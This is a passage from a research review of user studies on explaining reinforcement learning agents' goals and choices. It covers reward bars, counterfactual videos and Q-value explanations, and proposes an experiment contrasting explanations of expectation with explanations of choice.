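Three studies came closer to goal identification by asking about an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive on a motorway or play Pacman with different weights on each reward. Participants said which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or that it prioritised both equally. Some watched videos of its behaviour, and others saw still images with reward bars.

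People did better with the bars in both games, with 127 participants for driving and 159 for Pacman. For one driving agent that preferred speeding up to changing lanes, people who saw the bars were right in 44 or 55 per cent of comparisons, depending on how the researchers had selected the scenes. People who saw videos were right in 18 or 26 per cent.

Towers and colleagues found the opposite ranking, and the labels on the bars may explain the difference. Each bar carried the name of a reward, and the questions were about those same rewards, so participants could answer by finding the tallest bar. The forecasts in Ms. Pacman showed when rewards would come but not their source. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited their task too well. For Pacman, they had also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed.

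Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested a more informative way of showing behaviour. Their videos showed what happened after the agent's chosen action alongside what would have happened after its second choice. They used the driving game again and ran two experiments. In one, 115 people each saw a single kind of explanation, and in the other, 49 people each saw several.

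| Explanation | Correct, one kind per person | Correct, several kinds per person |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

The difference between the videos and the bars was not significant in either experiment, so this comparison gives little support to the claim that expectations are more revealing. The combination was clearly better than either alone. In the first experiment, it helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences, driving in the right-hand lane and changing lanes, were correlated. However, 26 of the 49 people who tried all three explanations ranked the combination last.

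An explanation of choice can also help people identify an agent's goal. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generated pictures of a Pacman screen with small changes meant to make the agent choose a different action. If the agent takes a detour and the altered picture has no ghost, for instance, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. Participants were asked to name the object that mattered most to each of three agents. They averaged 1.65 correct out of 3 with the pictures and 0.8 without them, even though the pictures changed the agent's action as intended only about half the time.

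People who saw these pictures were no more satisfied than those who did not. They were also no better at choosing which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game. To make that choice, they needed to know both each agent's goal and how well its strategy would work in Pacman. Someone deciding whether to release an agent has a similar problem, because they can know its goal without knowing what will happen when it pursues that goal.

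### Separating expectation from choice

None of these studies isolates the effect of showing people values instead of actions. To do that, researchers would explain the same agents in the same positions and the same medium, and vary only the content. They would also need to vary how far ahead the explanation looks, which the Ms. Pacman study could not separate from the other differences. With short texts, the four versions might be:

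| Content | Next step | Next 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | It expects no reward. | It expects eight rewards, the first in three steps. |
| Choice | It will turn left. | It will turn left, go down to the corner and come back. |

Comparing the rows would show whether expectation or choice is more informative, and comparing the columns would show the effect of looking further ahead. Both rows should name objects, such as dots and ghosts, or neither should. Otherwise a difference between the rows could come from the labels, as may have happened with the reward bars.

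Some of the agents should have misgeneralized goals, and the correct answers should come from their behaviour in new situations rather than from the training reward. Some should be actor-critic agents, to show how often people understand the critic well but infer the wrong goal from it. Participants should also be able to answer "none of these", because an investigator's list of possible goals may not include the real one.

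*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of explanation in nearly the same medium. The agent had to reach a green square while avoiding objects of a certain colour, and participants did not know which colour was dangerous. One group read the agent's average Q-values for going up and down, such as 9.84 and 9.66. Another read a sentence naming the source of the reward, for example that the path down passed dangerous blue obstacles. After two rounds with explanations, 18 of the 21 people who read about the source correctly predicted both of the agent's later routes, compared with 14 of the 21 who read the Q-values and 11 of the 20 who had no explanation.

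Only the difference between naming the source and giving no explanation was statistically significant. Both explanations described expected reward, so the experiment compares two ways of describing what the agent expects and does not test explanations of what it chooses. The explanations came from separate models trained alongside the agent. Their combined estimates predicted the agent's action 72 per cent of the time, so they did not fully account for its choices.

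Recent studies still tend to use the older measures. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to predict an Atari agent's next action and to rate how much they trust it. *CausalXRL* (2026) asks them to rate whether they could anticipate the agents' moves and how satisfying and sufficient the explanations were. Such ratings can miss an improvement. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 participants answer questions about how several agents worked together, but their ratings showed little preference for it.

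*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a design better suited to the search for misaligned objectives. A robot has learned a reward function that leaves the importance of some feature unclear. Participants sometimes watch the robot move according to that function, and at other times it tells them in words which feature it is uncertain about. They then demonstrate the correct movement, and the researchers measure how well a reward function learned from these demonstrations performs by the true reward. This tests whether people can repair an objective, which is more useful than naming it. But the explanation always identifies the right feature, so the experiment doesn't test whether a readout from the robot would identify it.
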